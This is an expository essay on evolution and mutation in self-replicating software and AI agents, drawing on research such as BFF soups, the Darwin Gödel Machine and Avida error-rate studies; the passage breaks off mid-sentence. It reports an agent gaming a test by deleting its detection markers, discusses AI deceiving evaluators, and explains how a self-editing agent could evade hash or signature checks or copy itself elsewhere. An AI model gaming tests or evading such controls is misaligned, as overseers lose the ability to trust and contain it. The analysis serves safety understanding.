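In Harris's own model, AI programs write their successors. A designed successor may have very little in common with its parent, unlike a copy with one wrong bit. Each program has fixed probabilities of proposing various successors. People decide how much computing power to give each program's successors, and this amount is the program's fitness. No design comes up twice, so the possible designs form a tree that branches from one original program.

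Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. In the simplest tree, every program designs one successor. If each successor is half as fit as its parent, average fitness falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and on towards zero. All the programs in a generation are the same, so there is no variance in fitness and selection has no effect. Only the mutation term changes the average.

An AI's less fit successor could be a step towards a much better design, so Harris judges a program by its *lineage exponent*, the long-run average factor by which its descendants multiply each generation. In one of his examples, each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit, and the size of the step halves with every generation. The original has a fitness of 1, so its successors have 1.5 and 0.5. Descendants of the weaker successor can never exceed 1, while those of the stronger one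 can approach 2. Any lineage that has taken even one step down eventually has a vanishing share of the population.

That tree leads to higher fitness because successors stay close to their parents. Harris also looked for a condition that would work for trees in general. Suppose every program has at least a probability η of designing a successor no less fit than itself, and let f\* be the upper limit of fitness among all designs in the tree. Harris proves that average fitness, taken as a geometric mean over many generations, is then at least η × f\* in the long run.

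Average fitness can still rise and fall forever. In one example, a main line of programs has a fitness of 1, and half of its offspring continue the line. The other half start side branches, and the fitness of new branches alternates between 0 and 0.5 from one generation to the next. Half of the offspring in a side branch are as fit as their parent, and the rest cannot reproduce. By Harris's formulas, the average fitness of the whole population eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.625. The geometric mean of these values is 0.5, which is the guaranteed minimum.

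A stronger condition, *η-locking*, rules this out. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. If f\* is finite, average fitness then converges to f\*, and almost the entire population ends up with fitness close to f\*.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose f\* is 10, η is 0.1, and some program with a fitness of 9.8 has produced a locked copy. Its locked descendants multiply by 9.8 per generation. They belong to the fast group, which is all locked programs with a fitness above 9.5. All other programs form the remainder. Those with a fitness of 9.5 or less multiply by at most 9.5. Unlocked programs with a higher fitness lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the fast group, so they add to the remainder by a factor of at most 0.9 × 10 = 9. The remainder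 therefore grows by a factor of at most 9.5 per generation, and the 9.8 line gains on it tenfold every 74 generations. The same argument works for any threshold between 9 and 10, however close to 10.

Locking matters because an ordinary copy inherits its parent's tendency to design poor programs. If only a tenth of a program's offspring are as good as their parent, that part of the lineage grows at a tenth of the program's fitness. A locked line grows at the full rate. Software can easily copy its own files exactly, but a locked copy also has to stop designing, and its fitness has to stay the same indefinitely. If people's needs changed, a locked copy could lose its fitness and be unable to adapt.

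Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its AIs don't communicate, form coalitions, merge their code or reuse parts of older systems, and they can't change how they design successors in response to people or other AIs. The result fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new design can then be so much fitter than everything before it that its offspring dominate the population, and most of those offspring may have a fitness of zero. Average fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values from time to time, but it is an open question whether it can keep falling back to low ones.

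High fitness in this model only means that people give a program's successors a lot of computing power. Harris shows that if an AI can earn some of that power by deceiving its evaluators, and its fitness is the sum of its deception and its real ability, then locking drives both to their maximum.

The theorem is also difficult to apply to real populations because they are finite. In the long run, the share of unlocked programs, the only ones that can design anything better, shrinks towards zero. In the mathematics, a tiny share is enough to continue the search. But a population of 1,000 programs could lose its last unlocked program while its best design was still far below f\*, and after that it could only select among the designs it already had.

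## Variation that does not come from copying errors

Replicators can produce new variants even when the hardware copies every bit correctly. Programs can overwrite parts of one another. An AI agent can edit its own code or train its weights further before passing them on, and a language model can paraphrase an inherited text.

### Programs that overwrite one another

Tierra and Avida start with a replicator that a programmer wrote. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with random bytes instead, filling a simulated soup with 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each in a tiny language named BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and nearly all the others do nothing.

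In each round, or epoch, the simulator joins programs end to end in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program and then splits it in two. A running program can move two pointers along the pair, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and increase or decrease a byte by one, so it can change both itself and its partner. Nothing scores the programs, and no outside routine copies them.

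One replicator from these runs contains the loop `[{.>]`, which works as follows:

- `{` moves the write pointer one place to the left.
- `.` copies the byte at the read pointer to the write pointer.
- `>` moves the read pointer one place to the right.
- `]` jumps back to the start of the loop, unless the byte at the read pointer is zero.

The program reads itself from left to right but writes from right to left, so the copy comes out backwards. The copy still works because the program is a palindrome.

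At the default mutation rate of 0.024%, replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. With random mutation switched off, they took over about as often. In further runs, the sequence of pairings was also fixed, so that no new randomness entered the soup after the start, and replicators still took over roughly half of the time. Replicators therefore didn't need mutation to appear, though it generally made them appear sooner.

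Few of these replicators can have been present from the start. In runs of 128 epochs, replicators took over only 3 soups in 1,000. These runs were long enough for a takeover, since a single hand-written replicator took over 22% of soups in the same time.

The changes that produced the first replicators were not copying errors in the usual sense, because nothing was yet copying itself. One program wrote a few bytes into another, and the result happened to do something new. Once replicators have spread, copying errors are harder to distinguish from other changes. For example, a replicator that overwrites only half of its partner leaves a mixture of two programs, which could count as a bad copy or as recombination.

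The programming language also affects how readily replicators appear. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte replicator, replicators took over nearly every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long, and no replicator ever appeared by itself.

### Interaction or random mutation?

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other. Two members of the team have since helped to test this more directly. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a single replicator, whereas the earlier study could notice replicators only after they had taken over the soup. They used a slightly different version of BFF and counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding a replicator:

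| Source of new programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because the two pointers can then more easily start 64 places apart, one at the beginning of each program. Random programs therefore outperformed interaction by a factor of about 50, but only after someone had chosen the bytes well.

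The same was true when the team randomly changed existing programs instead of writing new ones. With one byte in 200 changing at each step, the best choice of bytes produced a replicator after about 1.9 million programs, compared with 950 million when all bytes were equally likely.

So interaction can produce replicators without mutation, as the 2024 result showed, but it isn't an especially good way to search for them. Knierim and colleagues also doubt that it models recombination in living organisms well.

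A replicator still needs interaction to spread, since a program that never writes into another cannot multiply. When the team blocked interactions that combined too many pieces of previously copied code, replicators still appeared but could not take over the soup.

### Replicators that also solve problems

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added a computational task to such a soup. They used the machine code of the Z80, a real 8-bit processor, and put 524,288 random 32-byte programs into 32 niches. Each niche had its own polynomial for programs to compute, such as n² + n. A program that gave the right answer for three inputs had a 70 to 100% chance of running with a partner, depending on how many steps it needed. One that failed had a 30% chance. Solving the task didn't copy the program, so only programs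 that could also copy themselves benefited.

The first successful replicators were long chains of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. They left no room for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks fell as these replicators spread. Later replicators used the Z80's block-copy instruction, which takes only a few bytes to set up, and the number of solved tasks rose again.

Some of these programs copied only part of themselves. One that computed n + 1 wrote its first nine bytes into its partner, so the offspring kept the partner's other 23 bytes. Those 23 bytes did nothing, but a later mutation could bring such leftovers into use. How much this mixing contributed is unknown. Cicala and colleagues did not study it systematically, and most of the dominant replicators they inspected reproduced without it.

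Exchange between niches made a much clearer difference. Without it, programs solved only linear polynomials. When 5% of pairings drew the partner from the whole population, solutions to easy tasks could reach niches with harder tasks, and programs there built on them. Programs solved fewer tasks when the rate was 50%. An arriving program is a new variant in its niche even if it is an exact copy of a program elsewhere.

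The team also ran a version in which the simulator itself made exact copies, so random mutation was the only source of heritable change. This version solved the quadratic tasks in over 96% of runs on average, compared with about 50 to 60% when programs had to copy themselves. It solved the cubic tasks in 21 to 31% of runs, compared with 4 to 7% when programs copied themselves.

The exact-copy version did better, but its programs also had all 32 bytes free for arithmetic, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of exact copying from that of the extra space. It does show that a population can improve with exact copying if mutations come from another source. Here, mutations changed programs between copies, as Ray's background mutation did in Tierra.

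### Agents that edit their own code

A *Gödel machine* is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the new version will do better. Such proofs are impossible to find for most practical programs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their system begins with a single coding agent, which can view files, edit them and run commands. The weights of its language model never change, and the genome is the agent's own Python code. In each round:

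1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours high scores and agents with few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. It edits a copy of its code to make the change.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code.

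After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a routine that made several attempts at a task and chose the best. The improvements also helped when the team used a newer language model. With that model, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent.

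Such edits are much more likely to help than random ones. Schulte and colleagues sometimes found no variant that repaired a planted bug among 5,000 neutral variants of a program. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced only 80 new agents in a run, but each was expensive and the run took about two weeks.

The agents still needed variation and selection. When the agent that did the editing stayed the same throughout, progress soon slowed. The system also did worse without the archive, when each new agent had to build on the latest working one. In the SWE-bench run, the line leading to the best agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded those two.

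An outer program chooses the parents, as with the bus timetables, but this system passes the test that timetables fail, because a bad edit can leave an agent unable to edit code and therefore without offspring. The benchmark scores don't show how often this happens, so they can't be used to calculate an equivalent of the neutral fraction for deliberate edits.

Several later systems change how parents are chosen or what the agent can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the success of its whole line of descent, much as Harris's model does. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives scores of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for a later system on 60 SWE-bench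 tasks. These systems used different language models, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from better self-editing.

### Further training and retold text

A replicator can also change its weights by training. Qiu and colleagues' tuning method, for example, adjusts weights according to test scores. If the replicator then copied the trained weights exactly, all its offspring would start with the improved score. But training that helps a model with one task can make it worse at others, and the offspring would inherit those losses too.

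An agent whose genome is a page of instructions can copy the file exactly or have its language model write a new version for the offspring. If the page has 20 instructions and each has a 98% chance of surviving a rewrite, about a third of rewrites will lose at least one instruction. After ten generations of rewriting, the average descendant will have about 16 of the original 20, and fewer than 2% of descendants will have them all.

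These losses are copying errors if the model was meant to preserve the instructions, even though no bit has flipped, but they are edits if it was meant to improve them.

The changes are also unlikely to be random. A language model tends to produce wording that its training made probable, so repeated rewriting could push different texts in the same direction. Selection would then have less variation to act on, even though the texts kept changing.

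### How fast selection, learning and search adapt

Lo and Zhao compare three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. In each generation of their model, the environment is in one of two states, and every individual has to bet on one of them. Those who bet correctly have offspring, and the rest have none. A lineage whose members always make the same bet eventually dies out, so a lineage does best if its members split their bets in proportion to the odds of each state.

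Suppose the first state used to occur 40% of the time and now occurs 60% of the time. If p is the new probability and f is the share of a lineage that bets on the first state, the loss in the lineage's expected logarithmic growth per generation is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

A lineage that still follows the old odds loses 0.081, so it typically grows about 8% more slowly than one that follows the new odds. At the start, one individual in 10,000 already follows the new odds. Lo and Zhao simulated how long the whole population takes to get rid of 99% of the loss:

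| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 |
| The same, with one new variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, with ten new variants per generation | 3.9 |

With selection alone, behaviour is fixed, and the better lineage has to outgrow the other. It needs about ln(10,000)/0.081, or 114, generations to match the other's numbers. If it started at one in a million, this would take about 171 generations, and the time grows without limit as the starting share shrinks.

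Inherited learning does not depend on any member of the population having the best behaviour at the start. In the example, each generation closes 10% of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and passes on the result. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to 1% of its initial value when the gap falls to a tenth. This takes 22 generations, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1.

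In the fastest version, agents also search before they learn. Each agent generates variants of its behaviour, every variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator picks the best. More variants always speed up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. Even an unlimited number could close only half of the gap per generation, and learning would close a tenth of the rest, so the population would still need three generations.

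Searching also costs money. If generating and testing a variant costs as much as a generation of learning, Lo and Zhao's formula gives one variant per generation as the cheapest choice here. On harder problems, where each variant can close less of the gap, an agent should search less to save money.

With these odds, learning stays ahead of selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation. If it closed only 5%, selection alone would eventually remove the last traces of the loss faster. Learning would still reach the 99% mark first, after about 45 generations, because the better lineage starts out so rare.

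Two of the model's assumptions favour learning and search. The first is that neither process ever moves behaviour in the wrong direction, whereas real edits and real training often do. The second is that there is no mutation, so "selection alone" means sorting between two fixed types. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how much faster design is than copying errors.

### Fast progress towards the wrong target

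Search and learning need a target, and Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that has the wrong one. To illustrate their result with the same numbers, suppose the best behaviour is to bet on the first state 60% of the time, but the evaluator rewards agents for getting close to 70%.

Agents that start at 40% initially improve in both score and real performance. Once they pass 60%, their scores keep rising while their real performance gets worse. They settle at 70%, where the loss is 0.023, more than a quarter of what it was at the start. Generating more variants makes them reach 70% sooner but doesn't change where they settle.

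Selection can correct the mistake in this model if some individuals still have the right behaviour, because the number of offspring depends on the real odds and not on the evaluator. If these individuals start at one in 10,000, with an advantage of 0.023 per generation, they need roughly 400 generations to become as common as the others. Correction is slower when the wrong target is closer to the right one.

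Something similar happened in an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, cited by Lo and Zhao, that was meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions a later system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the evaluation makes it harder to tamper with, but does not help if it measures the wrong thing.

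### Breeding or natural selection

Researchers disagree about what kind of evolution AI systems undergo. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between developers would lead natural selection to favour selfish AIs. Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that the evolution of AI looks more like breeding domestic animals, because people decide which systems to develop further. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which AIs reproduce and compete without that control.

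The experiments include both breeding programmes and ecosystems. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeding programme because its designers fixed the tests and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could change neither. The BFF soup is an ecosystem because a program spreads only by overwriting others. The Z80 soup lies in between, because the experimenters rewarded arithmetic but left reproduction to the programs.

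For systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, Boudry and Friederich seem right that an agent doesn't become selfish by designing its own changes, as long as people choose which agents continue. But breeders get whatever meets the standard they actually set, as the agent that removed the markers did. Hendrycks's argument is stronger if agents can obtain their own computers and copy themselves, because their number of offspring then depends less on what people want.

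Lo and Zhao's model partly hides this difference because the behaviour that leaves the most offspring is also the one that developers want, so selection eventually corrects a bad evaluator. In an ecosystem of self-replicating agents, the behaviour that leaves the most offspring could easily be one that developers don't want. Selection would then favour that behaviour and might undo the work of a good evaluator.

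### Does design make copying errors irrelevant?

Copying errors hardly matter as a source of improvements in software that can redesign itself. At the illustrative error rate, more than 100,000 generations would pass before a beneficial copying error became established among 1,000 copies of the 27-billion-weight model, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score in 80 rounds.

Random variation is harder to dismiss than copying errors. If all agents rely on the same mistaken evaluator, they may all discard the behaviour that selection would need to correct the mistake. A random change could restore that behaviour, but it need not be a copying error. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so even their deliberate edits include some random variation. The Z80 experiment with exact copying relied on mutations that occurred between copying events.

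Copying errors can also erase deliberate improvements. Suppose an agent adds one useful instruction to its page in every generation, but loses 2% of the instructions each time it rewrites the page for its offspring. The page stops growing at about 50 instructions, because at that length it loses one instruction for each one added. If the agent copied the page exactly and edited only the copy, the page could keep growing.

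## How selection changes the error rate

In most of the calculations so far, the hardware or an experimenter fixed the error rate. But a program's own code can also affect how accurately it copies itself, for example by including a hash check. If the offspring inherit that code, they inherit the error rate too, and selection can change it.

Suppose 1,000 programs average 0.1 errors per copy, and a variant appears that averages 0.01. If 30% of mutations are neutral, 93.2% of the ordinary programs' copies are viable, compared with 99.3% of the variant's. The ratio of the variant to the rest therefore grows by about 6.5% per generation. If the variant survives its first few generations, its descendants outnumber the rest after about 110 generations.

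The ordinary programs produce ten times as many beneficial mutations as the more accurate copiers, but these usually come too late. If one mutation in 10,000 gives a 10% advantage, such a mutation establishes itself in the original population about once in 500 generations. By then the more accurate copiers have probably taken over, and among them an improvement establishes itself only about once in 5,000 generations.

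### Evolving error rates in Avida

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested this conflict between short-term and long-term adaptation in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*. They began each run with 3,600 identical Avida programs, each 100 instructions long, that could only copy themselves. A program's speed doubled for each of 77 logical operations it could perform. Each run lasted about 15,000 generations.

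They first looked for the best error rate by doing 50 runs at each of 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 errors per copy. The programs ended up fittest at about 4.64 errors per copy. This is surprisingly high, but many of the 100 instructions in each program may not have been needed for copying, since LaBar and colleagues found replicators with only eight. The earlier formula for the best rate, 1/(1 − v), gives 4.64 if about 78% of mutations are neutral.

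The best error rate also depended on the number of generations. Before generation 50, the populations with the lowest rate were the fittest. From then until about generation 230, a rate of 2.2 was best, and after that a rate of 4.64 was best.

The team then let the error rate evolve. Each program had its own rate, which changed by a few per cent in about half of all replications. Some populations started at 10 errors per copy and others at 0.001, but all ended up orders of magnitude below the best rate of 4.64. In the populations that started at 10, the rate fell past the best rate without settling there. In those that started at 0.001, it rose for a while but always stayed below a hundredth of the best rate.

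These populations adapted far less. The last column below converts their fitness into the number of doublings it would take to reach it:

| Error rate | Final fitness (ancestor = 1) | Equivalent doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.64 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 48 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 10 | 41,000 | 15 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 | 17 | 4 |

Clune and colleagues got the same kind of result with a different ancestor, with more or fewer rewarded operations, and with rewards that changed over time. The result also held when increases in the error rate were up to 1.6 times as likely as decreases.

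Contests between programs showed how selection had lowered the error rate. The team put programs that made 4.64 errors per copy in competition with otherwise identical programs that made none. The error-free programs drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations each time. Programs that made 1 or 2.15 errors per copy also won every time, but took up to 800 generations.

### Valleys in the landscape

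Clune and colleagues suspected that the shape of the fitness landscape was the cause. On a rugged landscape, valleys of low fitness separate the peaks. A population on a low peak may therefore need several mutations before its fitness improves, and until then a high error rate only does harm.

To test this, they replaced Avida's usual fitness landscape with one they could control. Genomes now had ten positions, each either A or B, and fitness depended only on the number of Bs. Every 300 generations the season changed, and genomes that had been fit became unfit. They created a fitness valley by giving genomes with intermediate numbers of Bs the lowest possible fitness.

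With no valley or a narrow one, populations evolved close to the best error rate, whether they started far above or far below it. As the valley widened, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell, eventually by orders of magnitude.

With a valley three steps wide, the best rate was 0.24 errors per copy. When equal numbers of programs with rates of 0.24 and 0.06 competed for one season, the 0.24 type took over in 149 of 250 runs and the 0.06 type in 24. The rest were undecided. The 0.06 type never won when one program of the 0.24 type started on the far side of the valley, so that the 0.24 type didn't need the right mutant to arise first.

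Such low rates evolved even though the more accurate type won less than a tenth of these contests. This happened because every change of season brings another wait, and with it another chance for accurate copiers to take over. Each success also makes the next wait longer, because programs that make fewer errors cross valleys less often. If a program has to change four instructions at once to cross a valley, halving the error rate makes the crossing about 16 times rarer.

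Engineers who use evolution to solve problems had run into the same difficulty. According to Clune and colleagues, letting the mutation rate evolve worked on toy problems, but on harder problems the rate tended to end up too low, and a high, fixed rate often did better.

### When higher error rates win

An error-prone lineage can spread if it produces a large improvement, because its descendants inherit both the improvement and the tendency to make errors. Biologists call this *hitchhiking*. If a lineage makes up 1% of a population and has ten times the error rate of the rest, it produces about 9% of all new mutations. But its errors continue to harm its descendants. With 0.1 errors per copy against 0.01, as in the first example, a 10% improvement puts the lineage only about 3% ahead of the others.

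Hitchhiking works best in asexual populations. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains that in sexual species a gene that raises the mutation rate soon gets separated from most of the mutations it causes. The review deals with harmful mutations, but the gene is separated from beneficial ones in the same way. A program that copies its whole genome keeps the gene and its mutations together, so an error-prone lineage gets the full effect of both its beneficial and its harmful mutations.

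Improvements have to be common for their benefit to outweigh the harm from other errors, which is most likely in a badly adapted population. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* makes this point about changing environments, which keep moving populations away from their fitness peaks. M'Gonigle, Shen and Otto (2009), in *Mutating away from your enemies*, draw a parallel with host-parasite arms races, in which each side is part of the other's changing environment. The size of mutations can evolve too. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes Earl and Deem's protein simulations, in which swaps of whole segments became more important than single changes when the environment shifted faster or further.

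Error rates may not need a changing environment to evolve upwards. In *The Point of No Return*, Mintz and Fu (2022) found that they can do so in some simple mathematical models where each type's fitness stays constant. The outcome depended on how the models represented mutation, so the downward trend isn't a general law.

### Parasites in Stringmol

*Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) reports that error rates rose in Stringmol, a simulator in which programs on a grid copy one another. When two neighbouring programs bind, one can copy the other into an empty cell. The copy instruction has a small, fixed chance of error.

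The team started 20 runs with 100 copies of a hand-written replicator, 65 instructions long. Parasites, programs that others copied but that did no copying themselves, appeared almost at once. Since they didn't need the code for copying, they could be much shorter and multiply faster. Twelve of the populations died out.

In the eight that survived, the replicators evolved to write their own code over themselves, one instruction at a time, before copying their partners. This *self-scan* normally changed nothing, but it used the same error-prone copy instruction, so it roughly doubled the mutation rate.

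Self-scanning protected replicators from parasites by slowing down all copying. If a replicator has 60 instructions, a parasite has 20, and copying takes one step per instruction, the parasite is copied three times as fast. Adding a 60-step self-scan before each copy raises the totals to 120 and 80 steps, so the parasite is copied only 1.5 times as fast.

The higher error rate therefore looks like a side effect. Hickinbotham and colleagues count it among the ways evolution itself evolved, and new types did appear faster once self-scan had spread. But they attribute self-scan's success to the delay. Repeating the experiment with a self-scan that never makes errors would show whether the errors also helped.

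The errors clearly did some harm, because new parasites nearly always came from damaged replicators rather than older parasites. Later replicators also tested whether a partner had certain code before copying it. At one point in the run the team studied most closely, only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic.

### What keeps organisms from reaching zero

In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why natural selection had not reduced mutation rates to zero, given that most mutations with an effect are harmful. He wrote that "no answer seems possible at present", but biologists now have two main answers.

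One limit on how far selection lowers the error rate is the *cost of fidelity*. Accurate copying takes energy and time, and *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* points out that the repair machinery also takes up space in the genome. At some point, the burden of reducing errors further outweighs the benefit.

Chance also limits how far selection can lower the error rate. Halving an error rate of U raises the number of viable offspring by a share of about U(1 − v)/2, so the benefit shrinks as U falls. In a population of N, selection can't reliably favour an advantage much smaller than 1/N, because random differences in the number of offspring are larger. For 1,000 programs with v = 0.3, the advantage drops below 1/N when U is below about 0.003 errors per copy. Biologists call this limit the *drift barrier*. It should be lower in larger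 populations, and *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that single-celled organisms with huge populations do have much lower mutation rates per generation than vertebrates.

In *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, Liu and Zhang (2021) tested whether yeast has reached the barrier. They grew 96 lines of yeast for about 1,500 generations and restarted each line from a single cell 80 times, which left selection almost no chance to act. If the mutation rate had already been as low as selection could push it, random changes should nearly always have raised it. But of the 44 lines they could compare, 19 had a significantly higher rate and 13 a significantly lower one. In ten of those 13, the rate had fallen by at least half.

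By one estimate, yeast's mutation rate is more than 3,000 times the drift barrier, and the human rate is about 20 times. Something must therefore be keeping these rates high, either the time and energy that accurate copying takes or the advantage of producing beneficial mutations. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* also suggests that organisms could copy their DNA more accurately than they do. In that experiment, populations without one DNA repair system quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means.

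### Why software may have no floor

Checking a copy with a hash takes little more computation than reading the file, but the drift barrier still applies. At the illustrative rate of 0.00043 errors per copy, with at most 36% of errors doing serious harm, the check would raise the number of viable offspring by no more than 0.015%. Selection would barely act on so small a benefit in a population of fewer than about 6,000, and if the check made each replication even 0.1% slower, selection would work against it. Software copies so accurately because engineers built accurate hardware, and selection alone would probably not have made copying this accurate.

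Selection for a lower error rate is much stronger when the rate starts out high, and in software the rate can then fall to zero in one step. A program whose own code mutates its offspring can lose the instruction that does so, as happened in some of Hintze's populations of small language models, whereas an organism has no single gene whose loss would stop all mutation. Programs in Tierra can't stop their errors this way because the simulator causes them.

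Once a lineage's error rate reaches zero, copying errors can no longer raise it, so it stays at zero until some other source of variation changes it. A lineage with a very low error rate can still produce a more error-prone descendant.

### Do replicators tend to keep some mutation?

According to one informal argument, replicators keep mutating at a significant rate even when they could copy almost perfectly. The parts of a genome have partly different interests, and each part benefits if the others can change, so even a tiny mutation rate should rise over time towards some optimum. The usual reply is that error correction lets a designed replicator avoid mutation.

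Clune and colleagues' experiments support the prediction only on smooth landscapes. Populations that started at 0.00001 errors per copy rose to nearly the best rate there, but not on rugged landscapes. The reasoning about parts also fails for a program that copies its whole file, because every part leaves the same number of copies. It fits better when parts can spread separately. For example, a page of instructions might pass from one AI agent to another without the weights, and it would leave more copies if agents were easy to change.

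Near-perfect copying is available to self-replicating software, but a replicator won't necessarily use it or keep using it. If designers have built in error correction and nothing else alters the code, the error correction will probably last, because copying errors that could disable it are very rare.

### Designs meant to prevent evolution

*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* quotes Perry Metzger's view that trying to get rid of Darwinian evolution is like trying to get rid of gravitation, because competition for limited resources always creates selection pressure. The post objects that evolution depends on quantities. Selection pressure has little effect if no new variants arise, so a designer could try to make viable mutants too rare to matter.

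People first worked on this problem for physical machines. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of self-copying machines built atom by atom, and the fear that they might multiply out of control. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace such concerns back at least to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, ask whether designers should prevent evolution in machines that would copy themselves on the Moon using local materials.

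It isn't safe to assume that software won't evolve just because it was designed. More than a third of Schulte and colleagues' random edits to ordinary programs left them passing all their tests. The assumption may be true of machinery, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues. Living things, in its account, are the product of many small, probable mutations, so other viable designs are only small changes away. An engineer's design did not come about in this way, and a random error is unlikely to turn it into another one that works.

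The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, went further in its nanotechnology guidelines, recommending that a self-replicating device encrypt its own blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it. No mutation would then be neutral or beneficial, so v would be zero. Some common encryption methods don't provide this protection, because a flipped bit in the encrypted file changes only one bit of the decrypted file. A program can get the same protection from a hash check that stops it from starting if its genome has changed.

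The *broadcast architecture* removes inheritance instead. The replicator carries no blueprint, and a central computer sends it instructions for each step of building a copy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares this to the ribosomes in a cell, which stop making proteins if the messages from the nucleus don't reach them. In software, every new copy could download its genome from a central server, so damage to one copy would never reach its offspring. The software's owners could also stop all replication by switching off the server.

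### How a mutant could escape

The position of the check matters a great deal. Suppose each new program checks itself when it starts, by comparing its hash with that of the original ancestor. On most PC processors, the instructions "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit. If a copying error flips that bit, the program will stop if the hashes match and run if they differ. The flip also changes the program's genome, so the hashes differ and the program runs. All its descendants will run too, whatever further mutations they have.

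If the parent checks each copy before starting it, the parent's intact code rejects this mutant. The mutant would get through only if the parent's check failed at the same time. At an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit, in a population that makes a million copies per generation, one particular bit would flip about once every billion generations, but two particular bits would flip together about once every 10²⁴ generations.

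An encrypted program has a different weak point because it must be in decrypted form while it runs. A mutant could escape by copying the decrypted version and starting it without the decryption step. That would take several coordinated changes, so it is very unlikely to happen by accident.

Whether selection would favour the check depends on what happens to a faulty copy. If the parent discards it and makes another, the check replaces offspring that would have failed. If the faulty copy shuts down, the check gains nothing and also kills neutral mutants that would have done well. At 0.00043 errors per copy, both effects are tiny, and the check's running time may matter more. If the check takes 1% of replication time, a mutant that skips it gains about 1% per generation and could go from one in 1,000 to a majority in about 700 generations. Selection would favour such mutants, so the design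 would last only because they almost never arise.

None of this stops an AI agent that can edit its own code, because the agent can calculate a new hash after each edit. A digital signature is harder to get around, because the developers would sign the approved genome with a secret key. Anyone could verify the signature, but the agent could not produce a valid one for an altered version. The agent could still delete the verification step if it were part of its own code, so the check would have to run on hardware or in an operating system that the agent can't change. Even then, an agent could avoid the check by copying itself to a computer that doesn't run it.

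## Neural networks and language models that copy themselves

In Tierra and Avida, the simulator adds the copying errors. A neural network that learns to output its own genome makes errors even when none are added, because its learned output is only approximate.

### Networks that learn to copy

Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved 1,000 self-replicating networks for 6,000 generations. Each genome is a string of 100 bits. A separate, fixed network translates the bits into a few lines of Python that specify the layers of a new network. The new network starts with random weights and trains on two tasks at once, recognising handwritten digits and reproducing any 100-bit genome it receives as input. It then receives its own genome, and its output becomes the genome of its offspring. Networks that recognise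 more digits leave more offspring, and offspring die if their code doesn't run.

Copying and digit recognition compete for the same training. The inherited code includes a loss weight, which sets how much each task counts, so the error rate can evolve. In the first 15 generations, the networks averaged 2 to 7 errors per copy. In the last 500, they averaged 0.04, so about 96% of copies were exact. Some mutations cut the error rate by 1.8 to 13% and lowered digit recognition by less than 0.1%.

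The error rate also rose at times. In generation 805, a mutation moved one layer of a network from copying to digit recognition:

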